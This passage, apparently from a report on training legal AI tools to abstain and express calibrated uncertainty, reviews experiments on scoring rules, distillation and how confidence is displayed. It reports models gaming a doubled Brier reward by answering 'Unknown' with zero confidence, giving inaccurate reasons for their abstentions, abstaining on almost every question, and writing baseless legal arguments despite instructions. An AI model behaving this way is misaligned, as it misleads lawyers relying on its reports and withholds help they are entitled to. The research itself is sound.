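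| Threshold *t* | Penalty per wrong answer | Score if the model guesses | Score if it abstains on the 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 76 | 70 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 52 | 70 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 4 | 70 |
| 0.90 | 9 | −140 | 70 |

In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested how the scoring rule affects a developer's choices. They had four leading models of late 2025 answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. The published scores imply that this safeguard cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% of questions to 14%, while its right answers fell from 49% to 42%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard, even though it removed two-thirds of the errors.

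When the question stated the scoring rule, the safeguard raised every model's score at every penalty. (With no penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.) Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. The experiment shows that a new scoring rule would favour more cautious models, but no model was trained under that rule.

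### Fine-tuning on labelled examples

The most direct training method is *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples for one task. The developer collects questions and labels each one answerable or unanswerable. For an answerable question, the target response is the correct answer. For an unanswerable one, it is a statement such as "No supporting authority found." Software then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make each target response more probable.

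A question can be "unanswerable" because the documents supplied do not contain the answer, as when a lease has no notice clause, or because the particular model would probably get it wrong. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) used labels based on the model's own accuracy. Moon estimated the chance that OLMo 3, a small open model, would answer each of 2,276 trivia questions correctly. The label was "answer" if that chance exceeded a threshold stated in the prompt, and "abstain" otherwise.

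Labels based on accuracy stop being valid when a vendor switches to a new model, because the new model will get different questions wrong, but labels based on documents still apply. Both kinds of label lose information. For example, at an accuracy threshold of 0.50, a question that the model gets right 55% of the time has the same label as one it gets right 95% of the time.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

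*Reinforcement learning* can use more of that information. The model writes its own response, software scores it, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. If the score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, stating confidence accurately doesn't raise the model's score. A *proper scoring rule* fixes this by giving the best average score for stating the true probability that the answer is right.

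The best-known example is the Brier loss. If a model states a confidence of *c*, its loss is (1 − *c*)² when it is right and *c*² when it is wrong. If its true chance of being right is *p*, the expected loss is:

*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*² = (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The model's stated confidence affects only the term (*c* − *p*)², which reaches its minimum of zero when *c* equals *p*. If a tool has a 60% chance of being right that a case supports a claim, its expected loss is 0.24 at a stated confidence of 60% and 0.33 at 90%.

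The other part of the formula, *p*(1 − *p*), is zero both when *p* is 1 and when *p* is 0. A model can therefore earn a perfect Brier score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence in it.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, showed that this happens in practice. They trained three small open models under different rewards. One set of questions required reasoning from several documents, but the researchers had removed two of the documents at random. A legal tool faces a similar difficulty when its search misses the controlling case. The table gives the accuracy of one model, Qwen 2.5 3B, on those questions.

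| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point for a right answer | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier loss only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 point for a right answer, minus twice the Brier loss | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| 1 point for a right answer, minus the Brier loss | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |

With the reward in the last row, a model that states its true confidence earns *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*², on average. This rises with *p*, so the model gains by finding an answer that is more likely to be correct. Doubling the Brier loss changes the average to 2*p*² − *p*, which is negative when *p* is below one half. On such questions the model does better by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong, such as "Unknown", with 0% confidence. In relative terms, the model's accuracy fell by more than half on the hard questions, where *p* is usually low, and by about 15% on the easy ones.

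Tan and colleagues call this behaviour hacking, but a designer of legal tools might want some of it, since saying "Unknown" when less than half sure is a form of abstention. However, "Unknown" earns the same reward as an invented holding given with 0% confidence. A designer who wants abstention should score it separately, as Kalai and colleagues' rule does.

The two approaches are closely related. Suppose an examiner draws a threshold *t* at random, with low values more likely than high ones (a density of 2(1 − *t*)). The examiner counts the answer only if the model's stated confidence *c* exceeds *t*, and then gives one point if the answer is right and deducts *t*/(1 − *t*) if it is wrong. Averaged over the draws, a right answer scores 1 − (1 − *c*)² and a wrong one −*c*², which is the reward in the last row of the table. Tan and colleagues prove that other weightings also make accurate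 confidence the best policy, so a designer could give more weight to the strict thresholds that suit court filings.

Tan and colleagues also provide some of the better evidence that grading affects overconfidence, because they changed only the reward, not the model or the questions. Training for right answers alone produced the most overconfident models, while subtracting the Brier loss from the reward produced well-calibrated ones. A stricter reward, which penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence, should not reduce accuracy in theory. But on one set of mathematics problems, it cut accuracy by 30% to 43%, depending on difficulty.

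### Copying a calibrated model

A developer who has no labelled examples can use *distillation*, which trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output of another, the teacher. A decision model makes a useful teacher because it gives a probability for every option. If the teacher assigns 55% to one holding and 30% to "none of these", the student learns to reproduce both figures, which show how uncertain the choice is.

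Demir tried this with a small model, Qwen3-8B, using Jev as the teacher. Jev's maker had trained its probabilities against actual outcomes. Demir used 10,000 questions from CaseHOLD's training set, some with the right holding removed. He trained one copy of Qwen3-8B to match Jev's probabilities and another on *gold labels*, meaning the correct option for each question. Each run took about 90 minutes on a single workstation graphics card. The table shows results on all 5,314 test questions.

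| Model | Accuracy | Wrong-commitment rate | False-abstention rate | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 43.6% | 21.8% | 58.1% | 0.504 |
| Trained on Jev's probabilities | 63.8% | 31.2% | 24.6% | 0.025 |
| Trained on gold labels | 74.9% | 38.1% | 7.2% | 0.023 |
| Jev (the teacher) | 63.9% | 30.1% | 26.2% | 0.056 |

The student's average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from about 50 percentage points to 2.5, less than half of Jev's. Otherwise it behaved much like Jev, and also declined about a quarter of the questions that had a right answer.

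As with Jev itself, the student's lower wrong-commitment rate makes it look safer than it is, because the rate excludes wrong picks from lists that contained the right holding. The published rates work out to about 1,030 wrong citations in total for Jev's student and about 1,070 for the gold-trained model. Jev's student also caused about 630 more unnecessary reviews. On these figures, it is the better choice only if a wrong citation is at least roughly 14 times as bad as an unnecessary review. Demir trained each version once, so another run could easily reverse a difference of 40 citations.

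The gold-trained model was also better at separating questions with a missing holding from the rest (0.889 against 0.777, where 0.5 is chance). A firm that wanted more caution could raise that model's threshold and would probably still do better than with Jev's student. Gold labels are therefore preferable, but distillation is useful where none exist. It also suits confidential work, because a firm can collect the teacher's probabilities on published opinions and then use the student on client documents without sending them to an outside service.

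The low calibration errors were measured on the same kind of question the models trained on. If the right holding is missing much more or less often in real searches than in training, the student's confidence could be off again. The student will also repeat the teacher's mistakes, so Demir advises firms to test it on their own work first.

### Reasoning past a missing fact

Many recent models receive extra training to reason at length before they answer. This helps with difficult problems, but AbstentionBench (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025), a test that draws on twenty datasets, found that the training can make models worse at abstaining. Ling and colleagues cite a drop of 24% from that work. This is probably because nearly all the training problems have answers, and the reward depends on reaching one.

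*AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) examines how reasoning models go wrong. One of its problems is to find the price of a 36-minute payphone call. The rate drops to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but the problem never gives the initial rate. Models often note in their reasoning that this rate is missing, then assume one and give an exact price. When Qwen3-4B had explicitly noted a missing fact, it still answered more than 40% of the time. A legal tool could make the same mistake if a lawyer asks how long her client has left to sue without giving the date of the injury.

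Li and Gu's remedy is a form of distillation in which a model learns from a frozen copy of itself. The copy receives a short instruction to answer if the question is answerable from the information given, and otherwise to abstain. The model being trained receives only the question. As it writes, training moves its probabilities for each next word towards those of the instructed copy. No one has to label the question or supply an answer.

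Ten rounds of training on the payphone problem alone raised Qwen3-4B's score on unanswerable questions from 47.0% to 86.1%. With the instruction but no training, the model scored 74.8%. But training also lowered its accuracy on answerable questions from 90.6% to 87.1%, and it wrongly abstained on 3.2% of them, up from none. The questions covered mathematics, history and science, and some came from AbstentionBench.

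These results suggest that reasoning training does not destroy a model's ability to notice missing information, and that a developer can restore abstention with a single training example. But two of the other problems that Li and Gu tried as the single example brought almost no improvement, and the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, did worse after training than it had with the instruction. Nobody has yet shown that an arithmetic problem can teach a model to notice a missing date or contract clause.

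### Abstention set off by the format

Training can also make models abstain when they could answer. When Ling and colleagues added an "Unknown" option to true-or-false questions, models often chose it on questions they could answer. An automated review of the models' reasoning found that in 40.6% of these abstentions, the model had reached the right answer before choosing "Unknown". Ling and colleagues attribute this to instruction tuning, a part of post-training, and argue that models learn to imitate abstention instead of using it to express uncertainty.

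The models' explanations for abstaining were unhelpful. When asked whether they had abstained because they lacked the ability or because the question had no answer, they gave the second reason at least 94.6% of the time. A lawyer therefore can't rely on a tool's explanation that it abstained because the law is unsettled, since the tool may have failed on a question that has a clear answer.

Better training examples can reduce the problem. Before training, Qwen3-8B chose "none of these" on 58.1% of the CaseHOLD questions that had a right answer among the choices, which may be the same habit. Demir's training questions always included that option, but it was often wrong, so training discouraged the model from choosing it by reflex. After training on gold labels, the error rate fell to 7.2%.

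### Scoring rules in the prompt

Developers could train one model for different legal uses if it reliably followed a confidence threshold stated in each prompt. A court could set the threshold at 95%, and a lawyer brainstorming arguments could set it at 50%. Kalai and colleagues found that the four leading models they tested abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. Moon found that smaller models hardly respond to the threshold.

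Moon tested four families of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages of training, and stated Kalai and colleagues' rule in the prompt. At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.90 changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the same increase made the models abstain slightly less. Some models declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a higher one, which is inconsistent if their confidence stayed the same.

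The models might have ignored the threshold because they had no good estimate of their own accuracy. Moon tested this by giving the models the probability that a proposed answer was correct, but they still barely took account of the threshold. One larger model, Qwen3-14B, did much better with the probability, but its decisions about its own answers changed little.

Training on the rule only partly helped. After training on examples at thresholds of 0.50 and 0.90, OLMo 3 answered 31% of questions at 0.50 but only 17% at 0.30, a more lenient threshold not used in training. A version trained at four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, as it should. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt made it answer 93% of questions at a threshold of 0.75, and the instruction had a similar effect on the two-threshold version. A lawyer who asks for a short answer could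 therefore disable this kind of safeguard without knowing it.

A vendor should therefore apply the threshold in ordinary software, outside the model, where the wording of a request cannot change it. Moon also tested this approach by asking the model in a fresh chat whether its answer was correct, adjusting the resulting probability with labelled questions, and comparing it with the threshold. The share of questions answered fell from 46% to 17% to 4% as the threshold rose from 0.50 to 0.75 to 0.90. The approach clearly beat the "I abstain" instruction at 0.50, but there was no clear difference at 0.75.

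### Refusing too much

A high penalty for errors can teach a model to decline everything. Suppose a model is right on 60% of its training questions and cannot yet tell which ones. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores −9, the model averages −3 per question when it answers and 0 when it abstains. The quickest way to improve its score is to stop answering, but then it produces no right answers for the training to reward. Moon cites earlier work in which reinforcement learning led to models abstaining on every question.

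Fine-tuning can have the same result if abstention is the target for most of the training questions. In Moon's first version, only 3.3% of the training questions at the 0.90 threshold had an answer as the target, and the trained model answered none of the test questions at that threshold. At 0.75 it declined almost all the questions, including about 94% of those where its original answer was right and had an estimated probability above the threshold.

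A developer can check whether a model abstains on the right questions by making it give its best guess after each abstention, as Zong and colleagues do. If those guesses are mostly wrong, it does. With their prompt, GPT-5 mini withheld 64% of the answers it would have got wrong and still gave 81% of those it would have got right.

Developers also need to distinguish abstention from refusals that follow a policy, as *The Missing "I Don't Know"* does in its scoring. If a chatbot declines every question about a tenancy because its vendor does not want it to give legal advice, it is not expressing uncertainty, and counting those refusals as abstentions would make it look more careful than it is.

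### Why law is harder

All these methods need reliable labels at some stage, and these are expensive to produce for legal questions. CaseHOLD's labels cost less because courts had already described the holdings in their own opinions. For most research questions, a lawyer has to read the authorities and decide whether the answer is right, and two careful lawyers may disagree. Tan and colleagues assume that every question has a definite set of correct answers, which excludes questions on which the law is unsettled.

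Labeling mistakes also distort a tool's confidence, as Tan and colleagues warn. Suppose a tool is right about 95% of the time on one kind of claim, but graders mislabel one answer in ten at random. The tool will appear to be right 86% of the time, and training with a proper scoring rule will lead it to state 86% confidence. That is below the threshold of 0.91 at *k* = 10, so the tool would flag every one of those claims.

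A few hundred good labels may be enough to adjust an existing model's confidence. For OLMo 3 at a threshold of 0.75, Moon's external check did worse than abstaining on every question when it used 100 labelled questions, better than that with 200, and only slightly better still with 2,540. The labels also have to come from the kind of work the tool will do. When Moon adjusted the confidence on one set of trivia questions and applied the result to another, the check answered too many questions at 0.75 and again did worse than abstaining on every question. Two areas of law may differ more than two sets of trivia questions do, so a firm should collect its labels from the kinds of cases it handles.

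Labels also go out of date. In 2018, a tool would have earned a reward for stating with high confidence that Kansas capped damages for pain and suffering. After the cap was struck down in 2019, the same training would have made the tool confidently wrong. CaseHOLD uses only opinions from before 2021. Training a model to judge the passage, court and citator result it is given is safer than training it on conclusions about what the law is. The developer would still have to reward abstention because ordinary grading favours a guess whenever a search fails to settle the question, as Kalai and colleagues point out.

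Commercial pressure works against training tools to abstain. Demir cites a legal study in which researchers told models to stop if an argument had no factual basis, and most of the models wrote the argument anyway. Training a tool on customers' ratings may strengthen this tendency. A lawyer who wants a supporting case will probably rate a plausible citation above a report that the tool found none, and she may learn that the citation was wrong only after she has rated it.

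Users can reasonably want an answer even when it is uncertain. Zong and colleagues give the example of an injured person who asks a friend about the deadline for filing a claim. If the deadline is close and the person cannot afford a lawyer, an uncertain answer from someone who has just filed a case in the same court may be better than none. But the person needs to know that the answer is uncertain. A rating that a user gives immediately also cannot show whether the answer was right. A vendor could ask for the rating only after the user has opened the cited source, and give more weight in training to citations that a lawyer has checked.

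## How to word and display uncertainty

A tool can estimate its confidence well and still mislead a lawyer by how it words an answer. Cybersecurity Law & Strategy (2026), a newsletter for lawyers, compares today's language models to a junior associate who sounds equally sure of every citation, whether she spent three hours confirming it or half remembers it from law school. Her supervisor can't tell which citations to check first. Lawyers already have ways to tell one another how well an authority supports a point, and tool designers can borrow from these methods.

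### Conventions lawyers already use

American lawyers put a short *signal* in front of many citations. A citation with no signal means the authority directly states the proposition. "See" means the authority clearly supports it, but the reader has to make a small inference. "Cf." introduces an authority for a different proposition that is close enough to help by analogy, and "but see" introduces an authority that supports the opposite conclusion. A lawyer arguing that a tenant can give notice by text message would put "cf." in front of a decision holding that email counts as writing.

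Lawyers often add a few words about what a cited authority found. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a law paper, uses "see, e.g." in a footnote to cite a study that found judges grant parole less often as a session goes on and more often again after a meal break. It then uses "but see" to cite a reply that attributes much of the pattern to the order of the cases. The reader learns that the evidence exists, that somebody disputes it and why, without a confidence figure. A tool writing for people without legal training should put the signal's meaning in plain words, such as "This case was about email, not text messages."

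Citator flags are less specific. A red flag on KeyCite shows that a case is no longer good law on at least one point, and the lawyer knows that she has to find out which one.

The closest thing lawyers have to a confidence scale is in US tax practice, where advisers grade the strength of a client's position in a formal opinion. UNC Tax Summit's *Ethical Issues Tax Opinion Policies and Procedures* (2022) lists five levels. The percentages in the table come from *Should You Get a Tax Opinion Before*, a guide by the law firm Wood LLP.

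| Level | Conventional chance of winning | Official figure |
|---|---|---|
| Will | Nearly assured | None |
| Should | About 60% | None |
| More likely than not | Over 50% | Over 50% |
| Substantial authority | About 40% | None |
| Reasonable basis | About 20% to 25% | None |

The Tax Adviser's *Tax return positions* quotes the regulations behind the lower three levels. "More likely than not" means the position has a greater than 50% likelihood of succeeding on its merits. "Substantial authority" depends on the weight of the authorities on each side, and both sides can have it at once. A "reasonable basis" must be significantly better than "not frivolous". Smith, in *Tax opinion confidence levels*, notes that "should" does not come directly from the tax code or the regulations.

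The unofficial percentages vary by writer. Another Wood LLP guide, *Why Tax Opinions Are Valuable*, puts "reasonable basis" at about one in three, while *Ethical Problems for Tax Lawyers* puts it at 10% to 20%. Few tax returns are audited, so it would also be hard to check whether "should" positions win 60% of the time.

The levels are still useful because they help determine whether a tax preparer is penalized. Someone who prepares a return that understates the tax can avoid a penalty if the position had substantial authority, or if it had a reasonable basis and the return disclosed it. A tax shelter position must meet the "more likely than not" level. A legal research tool could likewise tie its levels to actions, such as "compare with the passage shown", "read the whole opinion before citing" and "search elsewhere".

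The tax rules also prohibit an adviser from considering the chance that nobody will audit the return. Similarly, a tool should rate whether a case supports a claim, regardless of whether the court is likely to check.

### Seven forms of display

*U-Lens* (2026) sorts earlier displays of uncertainty into numbers, graphics and words. A legal tool can also show its sources and describe its search. The examples in the table are possible replies to a lawyer who asks whether a tenant can end a lease by text message.

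| Form | Example | What the user can do with it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal hedge | "A text message is probably valid notice." | Look further before relying on the answer | Readers disagree about what "probably" means, and it does not say what to check. |
| Percentage | "70% confident" | Rank answers or apply a cut-off | It looks like a measurement even if nobody has tested it. |
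| Mark on one claim | A flag beside the sentence about text messages | Check that sentence first | Unmarked sentences look safe. |
| Link to the passage | A link to the paragraph about email | Compare the claim with the court's words | The link makes the answer look reliable to people who never open it. |
| Search report | "No case on text messages found in this state's appeals courts since 2000." | Search other courts or try other terms | It can look like proof that no such case exists. |
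| Refusal with a next step | "The lease is missing. Upload it, or check its notice clause." | Supply what is missing | The user may take the refusal as a sign that her argument is weak. |
| Uniform disclaimer | "AI can make mistakes." | Nothing specific | It applies equally to right and wrong answers. |

### Experiments on hedges and percentages

Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a page of advice for designers, suggests first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…". It cites a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could look things up. Most also saw an AI system's answers, half of which were wrong.

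When the AI didn't hedge, participants agreed with it 80.9% of the time and answered 63.9% of the questions correctly. When half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge, agreement fell to 74.8% and accuracy rose to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges ("There is uncertainty, but…") had smaller effects that could have been due to chance.

The hedges appeared at random on right and wrong answers, so they didn't show which ones to doubt. They probably helped by prompting people to check. Participants in the first-person group reported searching the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones. But people who had no AI answers got 74.2% right, so the hedges mostly undid the harm that the AI's answers caused.

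Hedges should help more if they reflect how likely an answer is to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) asked 301 people to judge whether answers from three models were correct. People could barely tell right answers from wrong ones when they read the models' ordinary explanations, scoring about 0.59 to 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors, which is worrying for tools that write long memos.

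Steyvers and colleagues also had the models write explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's confidence rose and fell with the wording. They then selected the ratings in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people judged the model's accuracy better and were better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Because this was a reanalysis of existing ratings, it is weaker evidence than a new experiment with matched wording would be.

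Matching the wording did not help participants choose better answers themselves, probably because they did not know enough to replace a doubtful answer with a correct one. A lawyer with access to a case database can look the point up, so a warning could help her more.

A designer can't leave the choice of hedge to the model. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) reports that most models hedge poorly without special prompting or extra training, and that readers differ substantially in how they interpret the same hedge. It would be safer for software to choose from a few fixed phrases, based on a confidence estimate that the designer has tested, and to define each phrase on screen.

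A much larger experiment suggests that the choice between words and numbers makes little difference. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or a drug dose. Some screenshots included a high or low confidence rating, shown as a label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a chat bubble or a sentence with sources. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers 3.77 on average and that of low-confidence answers 3.62. The effect was small, and there was no clear difference between the four formats.

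Participants only rated a screenshot, so the experiment could not show whether a low rating would have led them to check the answer. It did show that their trust fell further after they learned an answer was wrong if the chatbot had expressed high confidence.

In eight interviews from the same study, users interpreted percentages differently. Some took the figure to be the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the source. One woman said that if the chatbot was very confident, she would assume it had already checked the answer and that she didn't need to. A legal tool that shows a percentage should therefore explain what the percentage measures, for example, "In testing, about 80 of 100 citations with this score supported the claim."

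In a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users by Warren and colleagues, 77% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident about a legal matter. But asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways respondents checked answers. They more often searched online or reviewed the chatbot's sources.

### Marks on parts of an answer

A single rating for a two-page memo does not tell a lawyer which sentence to check. Marking individual parts seems better, but it can backfire. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong, in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*. One group saw no uncertainty marks. Each of the other groups saw either a score for the whole answer, a diagram scoring each step of the reasoning, or red shading on uncertain words.

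Shading the words increased agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. The diagram made people less likely to check for themselves. Those who saw it opened the AI's links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without marks, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. No display improved accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in every group.

These results are a good reason not to shade words in a legal memo. The shading showed the model's uncertainty about which word to use, not whether the claim was true. A model might assign similar probabilities to "end" and "terminate" in a sentence that is correct with either word. But the three displays also differed in layout and in how the researchers obtained the scores, so the experiment doesn't show that marking parts of an answer is always a bad idea.

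A legal tool can mark claims based on a check against the source instead of the model's own confidence. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that evaluators should examine each important claim together with the authority offered for it. An authority may fail to support a claim because it comes from the wrong jurisdiction, date, or stage of a case. Unlike red shading, a mark such as "different state" or "overruled on this point" gives the lawyer a specific problem to look into.

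False alarms would make even these marks less useful, and the citation checkers that Liu and colleagues tested raised many. A lawyer who finds most flags wrong may stop reading them. A tool could reserve its most prominent mark for problems that ordinary software can confirm, such as a quotation that does not match the opinion, and use a less prominent one when a model flags a holding as doubtful.

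### Links that nobody opens

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, invited 303 people to ask ChatGPT anything they liked. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations, which were either relevant or taken at random from other participants' questions. People trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones. They trusted answers with relevant citations most, but five citations did not increase trust more than one did.

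Participants checked the citations in about 10% of the answers that had them (193 of 1,976). Those who checked reported less trust, but that may be because people check when they already have doubts. Lawyers have far more at stake than participants earning two dollars, but the sanctions cases show that some still don't check.

The tool should display the supporting passage beside the claim, so that users can read it without an extra step. Several of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred this because an excerpt showed exactly which part of the answer came from the source. The excerpt should include enough of the opinion to show whether the court was stating its own conclusion or repeating a party's argument.

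### Reporting what the tool did not find

Passages and marks can only help with what is in the answer. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, points out that a lawyer can check a fabricated citation or misstated holding against the record, but nothing in the text reveals a controlling case that the tool missed, so the lawyer can find it only by redoing the research. He reports that a New York judge sees this as a major problem with AI-generated filings, which often ignore controlling decisions from the state's appeals courts.

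A search report gives the lawyer some help with such omissions. If it lists the courts, dates and search terms, she can see, for example, that the tool searched federal cases but not the state appeals court that binds her judge. It should also show the closest results, since the tool may have passed over a relevant case. Ordinary software should write the report from the search log, because a language model could describe a search that never took place.

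When a tool refuses to answer, it should also display the reason, because "No case found", "the database was unavailable" and "this service does not give advice on tenancies" call for different responses from the user. The surrounding software should supply the reason, since models' own explanations for abstaining are unreliable. The message should also suggest a next step the user can take, such as a free library or a court help desk for someone without a Westlaw subscription.

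### Whether disclaimers work

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a fixed disclaimer in a study of 400 people. Each person answered two difficult logic questions from the law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars, first alone and then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. The advice was plain, came with the disclaimer, had uncertain words highlighted, or left out the direct answer so that people had to work it out themselves.

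All three changes made people less likely to follow bad advice, but generally less likely to follow good advice too. Only the disclaimer helped people choose better when to rely on the AI, and only on the logic questions. Highlighting had the least effect on reliance. Leaving out the direct answer encouraged people to rely on themselves but made them significantly slower.

A disclaimer can therefore help someone who sees it for the first time. But Bo and colleagues gave each person only four questions, and a lawyer might see the same notice thousands of times. People probably learn to ignore a warning that never changes, though this experiment was too short to test this. Villavicencio and colleagues observe that users often accept wrong answers even though all the major chatbots carry such warnings.

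None of these experiments studied practising lawyers or judges as a group. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 law students on topics including how often they verify AI output, but did not test how they respond to different wordings. Lawyers may do better than the public because they are trained to read citations critically, but deadlines could make them more likely to skip a link.

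### What Thomson Reuters says it displays

Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, has built its approach around verification. Colbert (2026), in *If You Can’t Verify It, You Can’t Sign It*, describes CoCounsel Legal, the company's AI product. She runs its litigation side, so this is the company's own account. The Verify function, launched in February 2026, lists every assertion in a research report next to the relevant source passages and suggests further research. KeyCite flags warn about cases that a court has partly overruled and about proposed changes to statutes. A "citation ledger" records each source and confirms that the AI read it. Another feature checks a whole brief for possible misrepresentations of the law.

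Showing passages beside assertions is probably the best of these ideas, because most people don't look up the passages themselves. The ledger offers less assurance than it seems to, since a model can read a case and still misstate its holding. Colbert gives no figures for how many errors Verify exposes, and does not say whether Verify lists the most doubtful assertions first. If it doesn't, a lawyer with a long report still has to decide which to check first.

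Thomson Reuters' *Responsible AI use for courts* (2026), a report based on 17 interviews with judges and other experts, recommends that courts choose tools with verified legal databases, links from citations to sources, and records of the basis for each analysis. Its safeguards don't include reporting unsuccessful searches, which would help with the omissions Williams describes.

### One question, three answers

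Suppose a lawyer in a New York state court faces an opponent who has no lawyer. The opponent used AI to write a brief that cites nonexistent cases, and filed it in July 2026. The lawyer asks a research tool whether the court's rules required her opponent to check for fake cases. The account of the rules here comes from Williams.

A bad answer sounds certain:

> Yes. Part 161 of the New York court rules requires AI users to check their filings for invented cases. The judge will sanction her.

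This answer presents the duty to check as binding in every court, but the duty comes from a model rule that each judge may choose to adopt. The answer also predicts a sanction that the judge may decide not to impose. A quick search would still seem to confirm the answer, because Part 161 is real.

An over-hedged answer avoids these errors by saying almost nothing:

> Some rules may apply to AI-assisted filings. Requirements can vary between courts and may change. This is not legal advice, and you may wish to consult a lawyer.

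Every sentence is true, but the lawyer using the tool still doesn't know which rule to read. The hedges also cover points that are not in doubt, such as whether New York has a rule on the subject.

A good answer is firm about what the rules say and specific about what is missing:

> It depends on the judge. Part 161, which took effect on 1 June 2026, contains a model rule that judges may adopt. Under that rule, anyone who files an AI-assisted document must make sure that it contains no fabricated cases. [Passage shown] The search covered only statewide rules, so it did not check whether this judge has adopted the model rule. The judge's own rules, as they stood on the filing date, should show this. A separate rule, 130-1.1a, imposes duties on anyone who signs a court filing, whether or not they have a lawyer. [Passage shown] It is for the judge to decide whether she broke either rule and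 what should follow.

The first sentence states what the answer depends on. The tool states the content of Part 161 without a hedge because the text leaves no doubt about it, and shows the passage because the lawyer might not open a link. The second paragraph replaces a general warning with one unanswered question and a place to look for the answer. The third paragraph adds a rule that the bad answer missed, which may apply even if the judge never adopted the model rule.

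The good answer contains no percentage because the lawyer can look up whether the judge has adopted the rule. A tool with access to the judge's rules should check them before it answers, and then it wouldn't need the second paragraph.

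## How judges and lawyers respond to machine advice

A warning in a legal memo or advice to a judge makes a difference only if the reader acts on it. Most research on judges concerns risk scores, which courts adopted long before chatbots existed. Most research on lawyers tests law students working with language models.

### Risk scores in real courts

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed the evidence and concluded that risk scores have had at most modest effects on release and sentencing decisions. They found no sign that judges rely too heavily on the scores, which judges often override. Nearly all the studies they reviewed are American, and their search was not exhaustive.

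The best evidence comes from a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the first report on the trial, describes it as the first real-world randomised test of how risk scores affect judges' decisions. At a first hearing there, a judge either releases an arrested person on a "signature bond", which requires no deposit, or sets cash bail. The researchers gave the judge the PSA's scores and recommendation in about half the cases. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases from the trial in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024).

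| | Recommendation hidden (943 cases) | Recommendation shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge chose a signature bond when the PSA recommended cash bail | 195 of 344 (57%) | 162 of 335 (48%) |
| Judge set cash bail when the PSA recommended a signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| Judge set cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

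The judge agreed with the recommendation about 70% of the time without seeing it, and seeing it raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points. Most of the agreement in cases where the judge saw the recommendation would therefore probably have happened anyway, so an agreement rate is a poor measure of how much a judge relies on a tool. The PSA's recommendations were also harsher than the judge's decisions. Following all of them would have meant cash bail in about 36% of cases instead of 25%.

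It is harder to tell whether the score improved the decisions, because nobody can observe what a person given cash bail would have done on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues get around this by using the random assignment. A judge can make two kinds of error: giving a signature bond to someone who then misses court or commits a crime, or setting cash bail for someone who would have done neither. Let *m* be the share of cases with the first kind of error, which records show, and *b* the share with cash bail. Let *r* be the unknown share of people who would misbehave on a signature bond. The judge set cash bail for *r* − *m* of them, so cash bail was unnecessary in *b* − (*r* − *m*) of all cases. The total error rate is:

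*m* + *b* − (*r* − *m*) = 2*m* + *b* − *r*

Random assignment makes *r* about the same in both groups, so it cancels out when one group's error rate is subtracted from the other's. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference between the two rates. They also estimated that the PSA alone would have made more errors than the judge on missed court dates and violent crime, largely by recommending unnecessary cash bail. A language model also did worse than the judge.

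These results complicate the argument for leaving predictions to a tool. In Kleinberg and colleagues' New York study, a purpose-built statistical model predicted missed court dates better than judges did, but in Dane County, a judge who always followed the simpler PSA would have made more mistakes. Before a judge defers to a tool's prediction, somebody should have compared that tool with judges on similar cases.

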